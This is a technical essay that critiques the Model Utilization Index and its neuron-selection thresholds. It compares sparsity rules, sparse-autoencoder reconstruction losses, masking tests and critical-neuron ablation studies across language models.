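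With this method, Gemma has a lower MUI than Llama on five of the seven benchmarks, the same on ARC-Challenge and a higher one on MATH. The largest difference in percentage points is on MMLU, at 9.6 against 13.0 percent. (The results include BIG-bench Hard, although the appendix says that Cao and colleagues excluded it because its prompts were too long for the autoencoders.)

Dictionaries of the same size don't necessarily describe their models equally well. The reconstruction loss measures how far the hidden state rebuilt from the features is from the original. On GSM8K, it is 4.2 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama, and on every benchmark Gemma's loss is more than a hundred times Llama's.

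If both losses use the same scale, Gemma's autoencoders leave out far more of the hidden state than Llama's. A lower MUI might then mean only that Gemma's autoencoders lack features for much of what the model represents.

But the losses may not share a scale, and Cao and colleagues don't say whether they do. If the loss is a squared error, a hidden state ten times larger gives a loss a hundred times larger, even when the reconstruction is equally good. Hidden states about 11 times larger in Gemma would account for the whole difference in loss. This is quite possible, since Chen and colleagues found much larger differences between models' highest activations.

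Dividing the loss by the variance of the hidden state would remove the scale:

unexplained share = mean squared error / variance of the hidden state

For example, if the variance were 100 in Gemma and 0.1 in Llama, Gemma's autoencoder, with a loss of 4.2, would miss about 4 percent of the variation, while Llama's, with a loss of 0.034, would miss 34 percent. Gemma's reconstruction would then be better, despite its much higher loss. Without the variances, the published losses don't show which model has the better dictionary.

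The comparison wouldn't be entirely fair even if the reconstructions were equally good. If a fifth of one model's features never became active, they would still count in the denominator, and that model's MUI could never exceed 80 percent. The two projects also trained their autoencoders separately, and even training the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same layer can produce different features.

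Cao and colleagues checked whether the results depend on the threshold by keeping the top 10 features per layer instead of the top 50, and by keeping features that score at least 90 percent of the layer's maximum. The results agreed closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.984. But every version used the same autoencoders, so the check couldn't detect differences in their quality. They write that the shortage of public autoencoders and the cost of training new ones "preclude fair cross-model comparison".

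## Does a fixed percentage hide real differences in sparsity?

The layer-wise top-k percent rule selects the same number of neurons in a layer for every response, for example 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. It selects 14 whether the response depends on five neurons in that layer or 5,000, so it can't show that one model, or one layer, is sparser than another on a given input.

A fixed percentage can hide large differences in sparsity. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained language models of several sizes, with ReLU and SiLU versions of each. They estimate that, after enough training, the 1.2-billion-parameter model needs about 8 percent of its feed-forward neurons per token with ReLU and about 38 percent with SiLU. The layer-wise rule would count at most 0.1 percent of neurons as activated per response in both versions.

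### When only reuse matters

One reply is that the MUI is meant to measure how much the selected neurons change from problem to problem, not sparsity on a single input, so it makes sense to select the same number of neurons for every problem.

This reply is enough when the model stays the same and only the data change. For instance, to choose a small subset of a benchmark, Wang and colleagues only need to know which problems activate neurons that the others don't.

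The reply is weaker when we compare models, because the number of places can affect reuse. Suppose five neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B account for nearly all of the layer's contribution on every HumanEval problem. The other nine of the 14 places go to whichever neurons score slightly above the rest. If those nine are effectively random, the 164 problems will activate about 9.8 percent of the layer, although only 0.03 percent of it matters. If the contribution were instead spread over 50 neurons, and the 14 places were always filled from those 50, the problems would activate at most 0.35 percent of the layer, so the sparser layer would have the higher MUI.

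The reply doesn't help if we interpret the MUI as effort, either. Cao and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models perform well because their training includes a sparsity objective, which they call "equivalent to minimizing MUI". But a model that sent each problem to different experts could be very sparse on each token and still have a high MUI.

### Four rules that let the number vary

Other rules fix something other than the percentage, and the number of activated neurons follows from it. The table compares four of them with the layer-wise rule at 20 percent, for one token in a made-up ReLU layer with ten neurons. The hidden state is a single number to keep the arithmetic short, so each neuron's contribution is its activation times one output weight.

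| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Contribution | Above zero | At least 20% of maximum | Top-p, 90% | CETT, 20% | Top 20% of layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
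| 5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.42 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Activated | | | | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The zero cut-off counts every neuron with a positive activation:

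aᵢ > 0

Counting every neuron with a nonzero activation needs no parameter, but it only makes sense for activation functions like ReLU that produce exact zeros. It also counts neuron 8, which supplies about 1 percent of the layer's output.

The fraction-of-maximum rule compares each neuron with the strongest one in the layer:

|aᵢ| ≥ p × max |a|

With p at 20 percent, the cut-off in the example is 1.6. Cao and colleagues call this rule "top-score" and take the maximum over all tokens of a response. The rule's weakness is that the cut-off depends on a single neuron. If neuron 1 had an activation of 80 instead of 8, the cut-off would be 16 and no other neuron would count as activated.

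Top-p keeps the smallest set of neurons that holds a given share of the layer's total activation:

Σ |aᵢ| over the kept neurons ≥ p × Σ |aᵢ| over all neurons

The activations in the example add up to 20, so top-p with a share of 90 percent needs a sum of at least 18. The four strongest neurons add up to 17 and the fifth brings the sum to 18.2, so top-p keeps five. An extreme value affects this rule too. If neuron 1 had an activation of 80, top-p would keep only two neurons.

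CETT, short for cumulative errors of tail truncation, looks at the layer's output instead. It leaves out the neurons with the smallest contributions and measures how much the output changes:

CETT = ‖Σ aᵢvᵢ over the omitted neurons‖ / ‖Σ aᵢvᵢ over all neurons‖

A neuron is omitted if its contribution aᵢvᵢ is shorter than a threshold ε, which is set as high as the limit on CETT allows. In the example, the output is 10, and leaving out neurons 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 changes it by 1, or 10 percent. Leaving out neuron 6 as well would change it by 30 percent, above the 20 percent limit. The threshold therefore keeps neuron 6, which has a small activation but a large output weight, and drops neuron 3, which has the third-highest activation.

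Raising the threshold can reduce the error, because the contributions of the omitted neurons can cancel, though Luo and colleagues say that the error always grows with the threshold. In the example, leaving out neurons 3 and 8 causes an error of 4.2 percent, and also leaving out neuron 7 brings it back to zero. This is probably a minor problem in a layer with thousands of neurons.

If all ten activations were between 1.9 and 2.1, the zero cut-off and the fraction-of-maximum rule would count ten neurons, top-p would count nine, and the layer-wise rule would still count two.

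These rules keep the main advantages of ranking within a layer. They don't depend on the layer's scale, and they select practically the same share of neurons when every neuron is split into two copies.

### Neurons that never fire

Meta's OPT models, released in 2022, use ReLU, so the zero cut-off applies to them directly. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) tested OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons had zero activation on every token.

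These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their remaining neurons also fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple patterns, such as individual words, and that a large model has enough neurons for some to specialize in each pattern. In line with this, they found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that fired almost only for one to five specific tokens, usually variants of the same word. They acknowledge that the dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

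The layer-wise rule would barely reflect this difference between layers. Each layer of OPT-66B has 36,864 neurons, and the rule would select 36 of them for each response. In a layer where 70 percent of the neurons are dead, the MUI cannot exceed 30 percent, but this cap has little effect when the test set is small. If each of the 164 HumanEval answers activated 36 neurons drawn at random from those that can fire, together they would activate 12.4 percent of that layer, compared with 14.8 percent of a layer without dead neurons.

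### Neurons that a model can do without

A neuron that fires doesn't necessarily matter. To find out how many do, Luo and colleagues combined CETT with a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their procedure searches for the largest acceptable CETT value:

1. Start with a CETT limit halfway between 0 and 1, the same for every layer.
2. In each layer, find the threshold that meets this limit and skip the neurons below it.
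3. Measure perplexity on a small validation set. If it has risen by less than 1 percent, raise the limit; otherwise lower it.
4. Repeat until the rise is 1 percent. The share of neurons still in use is the activation ratio.

In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this activation ratio was 61 percent lower than the one from the zero cut-off, so only about 39 of every 100 neurons that fired were needed.

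The 1 percent tolerance is a choice, but skipping neurons at that level did little harm, lowering scores by an average of 0.2 points on commonsense questions and 0.3 points on reading comprehension. At a tolerance of 10 percent, the losses were 0.5 and 3.6 points. The number of neurons a model can skip therefore depends on the task, and Luo and colleagues note that a different validation set could give a different ratio.

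They then fitted curves to the activation ratio during training and extrapolated to unlimited training data. The ratio approaches 6 to 8 percent in the ReLU models, which have 0.1 to 2.4 billion parameters. It approaches 38 to 41 percent in the SiLU models, which have up to 1.2 billion parameters and perform about as well on the benchmarks. The ratio falls during training in ReLU models and rises in SiLU models, so checkpoints of the same model may differ in sparsity too. This matters when tracking the MUI during training, as Cao and colleagues do with OLMo.

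The shape of a model also affects its sparsity. Among ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, the activation ratio rose with the size of the hidden state relative to the number of layers, then levelled off at around 8 percent. Parameter count made little difference. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the estimated activation ratio rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU.

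### The study of universal activation sparsity

In a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many neurons existing models can do without. Their study covers much larger models and needs no extra training. They applied top-p to every layer with a range of values for p, and recorded the average sparsity and the accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

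The table shows the critical sparsity in percent when top-p ranks neurons by absolute activation.

| Family | Sizes | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 50, 59, 69, 74 | 50, 63, 79, 84 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 44, 50, 52 | 45, 58, 62 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 47, 50, 71, 61, 72, 66 | 44, 53, 60, 60, 69, 69 |

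Larger models can generally drop a larger share of their neurons, though they still need more neurons in total. Base Gemma 3 needs about 89,000 neurons per token at 1B and about 345,000 at 27B, while its total number of neurons grows more than sevenfold. Szatkowski and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the activations, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in. This rank falls relative to the layer's width as models grow, which supports the trend without relying on a threshold.

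The trend isn't smooth, especially in Qwen2.5, but some of the jumps may be noise. If a model's accuracy is 65 percent, the 99 percent criterion allows a loss of only 0.65 points, so small random changes in the benchmark results could move the critical sparsity noticeably.

This finding seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues', but the two studies cover different ranges of model size. Luo and colleagues' SiLU models stop at 1.2 billion parameters, while much of the increase in Gemma 3 comes above 4 billion. Their SiLU models also become slightly sparser with size. The studies use different criteria, and Luo and colleagues controlled their models' training.

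Critical sparsity also depends on the choice of score. In the base version of Gemma 3 27B, it is 74 percent for the neurons' activations, 53 percent for their gate values alone and 42 percent for their up values. So when someone says that a model is 74 percent sparse, we need to know which values they ranked and how much accuracy loss they allowed.

Critical sparsity and the MUI can rank models in opposite orders. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct needs about 31 percent of its neurons per token and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 40 percent, so the larger model is sparser. Yet its MUI is about twice as high. The two comparisons use different benchmarks, but their results don't necessarily conflict, because the MUI also depends on how much a model reuses the same neurons.

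Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks. Models tended to tolerate more sparsity on benchmarks where they were more accurate, but not consistently. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore doubt that a threshold calibrated on one dataset will work on others. Of two versions of Qwen3-4B, the reasoning version was slightly more robust on GSM8K but lost accuracy faster on a variant of MMLU. Dropping neurons made its answers longer, and more of them hit the length limit. Accuracy can therefore fall for reasons other than missing knowledge.

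In mixture-of-experts models, top-p can show sparsity within the experts that run. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B can drop at least as large a share of their neurons as dense models can. Some experts were much sparser than the average for their layer. A layer's average sparsity hardly changed from task to task, unlike in dense models, perhaps because differences between experts cancel out. OLMoE-7B-A1B, a smaller model, was less sparse, but its sparsity was equally stable across tasks.

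They also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which works on a whole passage at once, filling in masked tokens over many steps. It has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B. Its critical sparsity averaged 68 percent over ten benchmarks, ranging from 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52 percent, but on a different set of benchmarks. On three benchmarks used for both models, LLaDA tolerated only slightly more sparsity.

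The diffusion results also show that neuron reuse can fall within a single model while sparsity stays about the same. On HumanEval, LLaDA's sparsity stayed at around 80 percent from the first step to the last, but the overlap between the neurons active at a given step and those active at the first step fell rapidly. Counting the active neurons at each step would not have revealed this change. The layer-wise rule, which fixes the percentage of neurons treated as active, cannot show a change in their number.

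### Is the percentage at fault, or the comparison?

If layers differ so much in sparsity, a rule that keeps the same number of neurons in each layer should do worse than one that adapts. Luo and colleagues found that CETT, which adapts, raised perplexity less than a fixed-number rule at the same average sparsity. But CETT also ranked neurons by the length of their contribution, while the fixed-number rule ranked them by absolute gate value. This difference in ranking may account for some or all of CETT's advantage.

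When Szatkowski and colleagues changed only the sparsity rule in the smallest model of each family, top-p and a fixed number per layer preserved about the same accuracy at the same sparsity, while the fraction-of-maximum rule did worse in some settings. A fixed percentage may therefore lose little within one small model. Comparing models is harder, because the same percentage may barely affect one model but damage another. Top-p doesn't fully solve this problem, since larger models keep their accuracy at lower values of p than smaller ones.

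The rules therefore answer different questions, depending on what they hold constant across models.

| Rule | Held constant | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-wise top-k percent | Share of places per layer | How much do the strongest neurons change between problems? |
| Above zero | Cut-off at exactly zero | How many neurons have any effect? |
| Fraction of maximum | Cut-off relative to the strongest neuron | How many neurons come close to the strongest? |
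| Top-p with a fixed p | Share of total activation | How concentrated is the activation? |
| CETT with a fixed limit | Relative error in each layer's output | How many neurons does a layer need to give nearly the same output? |
| CETT with a 1% rise in perplexity | Loss in predicting a validation text | How many neurons does the model need to predict text nearly as well? |
| Critical sparsity | Loss of accuracy on a benchmark | How many neurons does the model need to do a task nearly as well? |

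We can't simply use either of the last two rules in the MUI. If each token activated an independently chosen 31 percent of a model's neurons, ten tokens would activate about 97 percent of them. Real tokens share many neurons, but the union over a whole benchmark would probably still include almost every neuron in every model.

A smaller p would avoid this. A researcher could keep the smallest set of neurons that holds, say, 5 percent of a layer's total activation, then take the union over problems. The number of neurons selected would vary with the model, so the researcher would have to report the average share selected per problem alongside the MUI.

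## How does the choice of k change the result, and what justifies a particular k?

Under the layer-wise rule, the researcher chooses only one number, the percentage k. Both MUI papers set it at 0.1 percent. A larger k raises every model's MUI, but in practice it raises some by a larger factor than others, and some models change places in the ranking.

### From 0.08 to 0.2 percent

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports the MUI of 13 mixture-of-experts models on seven benchmarks with k at 0.08, 0.1 and 0.2 percent. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, these settings give each response 74, 92 and 185 places per layer. The table shows the MUI, in percent, of six of the models on MMLU.

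| Model | k = 0.08% | k = 0.1% | k = 0.2% | Factor from 0.1% to 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.8 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 1.71 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 19.4 | 23.1 | 37.9 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-Next | 22.1 | 25.7 | 38.3 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.4 | 26.1 | 36.1 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31.5 | 35.4 | 48.0 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 32.1 | 1.35 |

Doubling k nearly always less than doubles the MUI. Across all models and benchmarks, the MUI rises by a factor of 1.35 to 2.0. The factor reaches 2.0 only for Qwen1.5-MoE on the two coding benchmarks, where the published values are small and rounded (1.4 and 2.8 percent on HumanEval, for example).

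The main reason is overlap, as it was with the fixed count of 15 neurons. On MMLU, up to 15 of the 4,000 problems activate the average activated neuron in Qwen3-30B-A3B at a threshold of 0.1 percent, and up to 22 do at 0.2 percent.

Overlap grows as the MUI rises, because fewer neurons are left to add. In DeepSeek-V2, the MMLU problems activate 35 percent of all neurons at the 0.1 percent threshold, so even a neuron picked at random would have about a one in three chance of already being in the collection. This is why the factors are lowest on MMLU, which has the highest MUI, and highest on HumanEval, which has the lowest.

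Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-Coder-30B start at nearly the same MUI on MMLU, 23.1 and 23.7 percent, but a larger k raises Qwen1.5-MoE by 14.8 points and Qwen3-Coder-30B by 8.4. Saturation doesn't explain this difference. The neurons that rank just below the 0.1 percent cut-off probably vary more from problem to problem in Qwen1.5-MoE.

A made-up example shows how the choice of k can reverse a comparison. Two models each have one layer of ten neurons and answer three problems. The table lists the two highest-ranked neurons for each problem.

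| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | MUI, top 10% | MUI, top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Q | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 20% | 50% |

Including the second-ranked neurons doesn't change Model P's MUI, because they all already ranked first on another problem. Model Q's second-ranked neurons are all new, and its MUI more than doubles, so a factor of two isn't a mathematical limit on the increase.

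Shared experts might produce a pattern like model Q's. If neurons in the shared experts take the top places on every problem, a larger k would bring in neurons from the routed experts, which vary more. Qwen1.5-MoE fits this, since 57 percent of its key experts on GSM8K are shared, the highest proportion of the five models for which *Beyond Benchmarks* reports it. But shared experts can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Next has the lowest proportion, 7 percent, and its MUI also rises faster than most.

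Changing k also reverses the order of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU. Qwen3-Next's MUI is 1.3 points lower at 0.08 percent and 0.4 points lower at 0.1 percent, but 2.2 points higher at 0.2 percent. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses this pair as an example of a newer model with a lower MUI than its predecessor. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen3-Next has the lower MUI at all three thresholds.

The value of the MUI depends on k even when the ranking of the models doesn't. Cao and colleagues fit a curve to MUI and accuracy, extend it to perfect accuracy and get an MUI of about 9.77 percent, which they suggest may be a "limit compression ratio". With k at 0.2 percent, the same procedure would almost certainly give a higher number, so the 9.77 percent figure reflects the choice of threshold as well as the models.

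### One correlation for seven benchmarks

*Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that its findings are stable across thresholds because the results have a Pearson correlation of 0.9958 and a Spearman correlation of 0.9965 with those at 0.1 percent. (A Pearson correlation compares the values themselves and not just their order. The paper gives one pair of correlations for the two alternative thresholds together.)

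Pooling all the benchmarks raises these figures, as it does the correlations between scoring methods. At k = 0.1 percent, the average over the 13 models is 2.2 percent on HumanEval and 23.2 percent on MMLU. Differences between benchmarks account for about 77 percent of the variance in the 91 values.

We can work out how much of the correlation this guarantees by randomly shuffling the 13 models' values at 0.2 percent within each benchmark. The shuffled results would contain no information about which model has the higher MUI, but their pooled Pearson correlation with the results at 0.1 percent would still average about 0.77.

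Calculating the correlation within each benchmark avoids this problem. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the 13 models' MUI at the 0.1 and 0.2 percent thresholds, calculated from the published values, and the number of model pairs, out of 78, whose order changes.

| Benchmark | Problems | Factor from 0.1% to 0.2% | Spearman correlation | Pairs that change order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
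| HumanEval | 164 | 1.62–2.00 | 0.99 | 1 |
| MBPP | 500 | 1.58–2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.47–1.81 | 0.90 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.53–1.90 | 0.99 | 0 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 2,000 | 1.52–1.88 | 0.98 | 3 |
| MMLU | 4,000 | 1.35–1.71 | 0.94 | 5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.42–1.79 | 0.98 | 2 |

The order of the models is quite stable. Only 19 of 546 pairs change places, and ten of those involve Qwen1.5-MoE, which goes from a tie for eighth-highest to fourth on ARC and from a tie for eighth to fifth on MMLU. So the conclusion in *Beyond Benchmarks* is largely right for this range of k, although the pooled correlation is poor evidence for it.

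Small differences between models can reverse when k changes. On MMLU, Qwen3-30B-A3B's MUI is 3.0 points higher than Qwen1.5-MoE's at 0.1 percent and 1.8 points lower at 0.2 percent. A difference of that size at a single threshold therefore doesn't establish which model reuses its neurons more.

The range is also narrow, since the largest k is only 2.5 times the smallest. The step from 0.08 to 0.1 percent is too small to test much, and it leaves the order on MMLU and ARC unchanged except for ties. We can't tell from these results whether the order would hold at 0.01 or 1 percent.

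### Wider sweeps

Cao and colleagues tried three thresholds on sparse autoencoder features, covering a wider range. The table gives the MUI in percent, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Benchmark | Top 50 | Top 10 | 0.9 of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.03 |
| MBPP | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 1.9, 1.7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.24, 0.21 |
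| MATH | 2.0, 2.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.31, 0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2, 3.2 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.44, 0.40 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 3.9, 2.2 | 1.4, 0.7 | 0.62, 0.31 |
| MMLU | 13.0, 9.6 | 5.6, 4.8 | 2.89, 1.79 |

The two models sometimes tie but never switch order, though the size of the difference between them changes. On MMLU, Llama's MUI is 17 percent higher than Gemma's with 10 features, 35 percent higher with 50, and 61 percent higher with the fraction-of-maximum rule.

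The published Spearman correlation of 0.984 again pools the benchmarks, and with two models it contains very little information about their order. Swapping Llama's and Gemma's values on every benchmark in the top-50 column would completely reverse the result, but the swapped column would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the original.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the neurons that contribute most to each task in six models and calculates how much these sets of neurons overlap for tasks from the same domain and for tasks from different domains. With the top 0.05 percent of positively contributing neurons, the overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains. The ratio falls to 1.4 when k is a hundred times larger, at 5 percent.

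The direction of the result is the same throughout, but a reader who saw only one of the two numbers would get a very different impression of how specialized the neurons are. The paper's explanation is that a larger k adds weaker, less specialized neurons that many tasks share. It also notes that some of the decline is purely mathematical, because larger sets drawn from the same neurons overlap more. For two random sets that each contain a share p of all neurons, the expected overlap is about

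overlap by chance = p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.025 percent for p = 0.05 percent and 2.6 percent for p = 5 percent. Subtracting it from the measured overlap, or dividing the measured overlap by it, would make results at different thresholds easier to compare.

### Switching off the selected neurons

Testing several values of k can show how much the choice affects the result, but not which value is right. To justify 0.1 percent, both MUI papers mask the selected neurons, setting them to zero, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. If the neurons matter for a task, the model should get worse at it.

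Cao and colleagues ran their main test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with further results for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, as follows.

1. Select the activated neurons for one dataset, either ARC or GSM8K, at a given k.
2. Set these neurons to zero and measure the accuracy on both datasets.
3. Repeat with larger values of k.
4. For comparison, set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

Masking more neurons steadily reduced accuracy, and did so much faster than masking random neurons. Masking the ARC neurons reduced accuracy on ARC and GSM8K almost equally, with a rapid decline for k between 0 and 20. Masking the GSM8K neurons reduced accuracy sharply on GSM8K but much more gradually on ARC.

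Cao and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the content of the datasets. In their view, ARC requires mathematical reasoning as well as other abilities, so the neurons used for ARC include those used for GSM8K, but not the other way round. They conclude that their threshold can separate neurons for different abilities.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports the same pattern, with the sharpest drop when k is between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, but it isn't clear which model produced this result. The main figure shows GPT-OSS according to the text, but Llama-3-8B, the dense model from the earlier paper, according to its caption. If the caption is right, the figure may not be an independent test. The captions of three other masking figures in the appendix omit the model's name.

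### Why GSM8K may suffer more

Besides the datasets' content, another possible reason for the asymmetry is that the two masks may have very different sizes. The papers don't specify how they combine neurons from different problems into one mask, but the natural reading is that they mask every neuron that at least one problem activated. In that case, the share of masked neurons is the MUI.

We can estimate that share for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a combined score in the same paper, which divides accuracy by the square root of the MUI. On ARC, the model has an accuracy of 82.1 percent and a combined score of 30.4, so its MUI is (82.1 / 30.4)², or 7.3 percent. The same calculation gives 4.0 percent for GSM8K. With k at 0.1 percent, the ARC mask would contain about 33,000 of the model's 458,752 neurons and the GSM8K mask about 18,000. The ARC mask may cause a larger drop in performance on the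 other dataset simply because it is nearly twice as large.

The same difference exists in GPT-OSS-20B, whose MUI at the 0.1 percent threshold is 3.2 percent on ARC and 1.6 percent on GSM8K. A fairer test would mask equal numbers of neurons from each dataset. The random baseline doesn't correct for the unequal numbers, because it matches the number of neurons only within each test.

GSM8K may also be easier to disrupt. A GSM8K answer takes several steps of arithmetic, and one wrong number usually makes the answer wrong. ARC questions are multiple-choice, so a damaged model can still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. A mask that harmed both abilities equally could therefore lower GSM8K accuracy more than ARC accuracy.

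### What masking can and can't show about k

The masking tests are good evidence that the rule selects neurons that matter. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons does far less harm, and the GSM8K mask harms one task more than the other.

Almost any method that picks strong neurons should beat a random baseline, because most neurons contribute little to any given token. To test whether the selected neurons matter for the task specifically, the researchers could select neurons the same way using unrelated text, mask the same number and compare the results.

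Showing that the neurons above a cut-off matter also doesn't show that the cut-off is in the right place. Both papers argue that 0.1 percent is a good choice because accuracy drops rapidly in that range. But a rapid drop at a given k suggests that the neurons ranked around that k are important too. If accuracy falls most between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, a cut-off at 0.1 percent leaves out neurons whose removal lowers accuracy a lot. The boundary between important and unimportant neurons should be where the accuracy curve flattens.

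Even the flat part of the curve can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of ARC questions correctly. Masking the top 0.1 percent of neurons lowers its accuracy to 65 percent, masking 0.2 percent lowers it to 30 percent, and masking 0.3 percent lowers it to 25 percent. The curve then stays flat because guessing would also score 25 percent. Neurons beyond the top 0.3 percent might still matter, but the test could no longer detect their effect.

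A rapid decline over a range also doesn't justify choosing one value within it over another. Cao and colleagues don't give the unit of the range from 0 to 20, but it is probably neurons per layer. In Llama-3-8B, 0.1 percent of a layer is 14 neurons, which would fall within this range, but so would any number from 1 to 19 (0.007 to 0.13 percent of the layer's width). The 28 neurons that make up 0.2 percent would fall outside it.

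Masking only the neurons added when k rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would test the boundary more directly. If that did no more harm than masking neurons selected from unrelated text, the cut-off at 0.1 percent would look reasonable. In the published tests, each larger mask contains all the smaller ones, so we can't tell whether the added neurons matter by themselves or only once the model has lost the stronger ones.

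Masking the top neurons tests whether a model needs them, but testing whether they are enough leads to a very different threshold. Szatkowski and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs about 40 percent of its neurons per token to keep 99 percent of its accuracy, so the 0.1 percent that the MUI counts is only a small part of what the model uses.

### A few neurons that can break a model

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that a model can fail after losing far fewer neurons than the MUI rule selects. They searched 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of neurons whose loss causes such a failure. They added random noise to a short text's input vectors 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they masked neurons in that order, one more at a time, until the model's perplexity on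 the text had risen at least tenfold.

The table shows some of the results, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1,480,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
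| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters also scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Perplexity stayed almost normal while they masked the first few neurons, then jumped once they had masked the whole set. They found the same neurons with different kinds of text and different languages, which suggests that these neurons support language processing in general rather than a particular task.

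*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports the same result in models that process images as well as text. Masking a handful of critical neurons ruined the output, while masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. In one case there were four critical neurons, two near the start of the language model and two near its end.

These studies use the word "neuron" differently. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, whereas Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million hidden units in its feed-forward blocks. Most of the critical neurons are in the last matrix of the block, so they may be coordinates of the block's output. If so, masking one could remove everything that a whole layer of hidden units contributes to that coordinate. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of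 the Language Core*, more neurons generally had to be masked at the gate than at the last matrix, which is consistent with this explanation.

The findings still make 0.1 percent harder to defend. If a few of the hidden units are critical in this sense and score highly on every response, they would enter the mask at a low k, and accuracy would collapse on every task whether or not the other neurons in the mask mattered. The steep part of the curve would then mark the k at which the last critical neuron entered.

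If a model collapsed only when five critical neurons were all masked, the random baseline would almost never reveal it, because a random mask of 7.3 percent of the model's neurons would include all five about once in 500,000 tries.

The GSM8K results count at least partly against this explanation. If the GSM8K mask had contained a full critical set at a low k, accuracy on ARC should have collapsed too, but it declined only gradually. The ARC mask is harder to judge because it reduced accuracy on both datasets at nearly the same rate. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after applying each mask would help, because a mask that removes only task-specific neurons should barely change perplexity.

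Whether a mask includes critical neurons may depend on the score used to rank neurons. When Qin and colleagues ranked them by activation or gradient size instead, masking up to 1,000 in the three largest models raised perplexity only modestly. Neither MUI paper checks how critical neurons rank by projection.

### How to choose and report k

In some uses of activated neurons, a threshold can be judged by how well the resulting system performs its task. *ForeSight* (2026), a method for detecting safety risks from a model's internal activity, keeps the neurons that hold a given share of a total importance score. On a safety benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, performance was poor when the share was very small, peaked at around 0.35 and didn't consistently improve beyond that.

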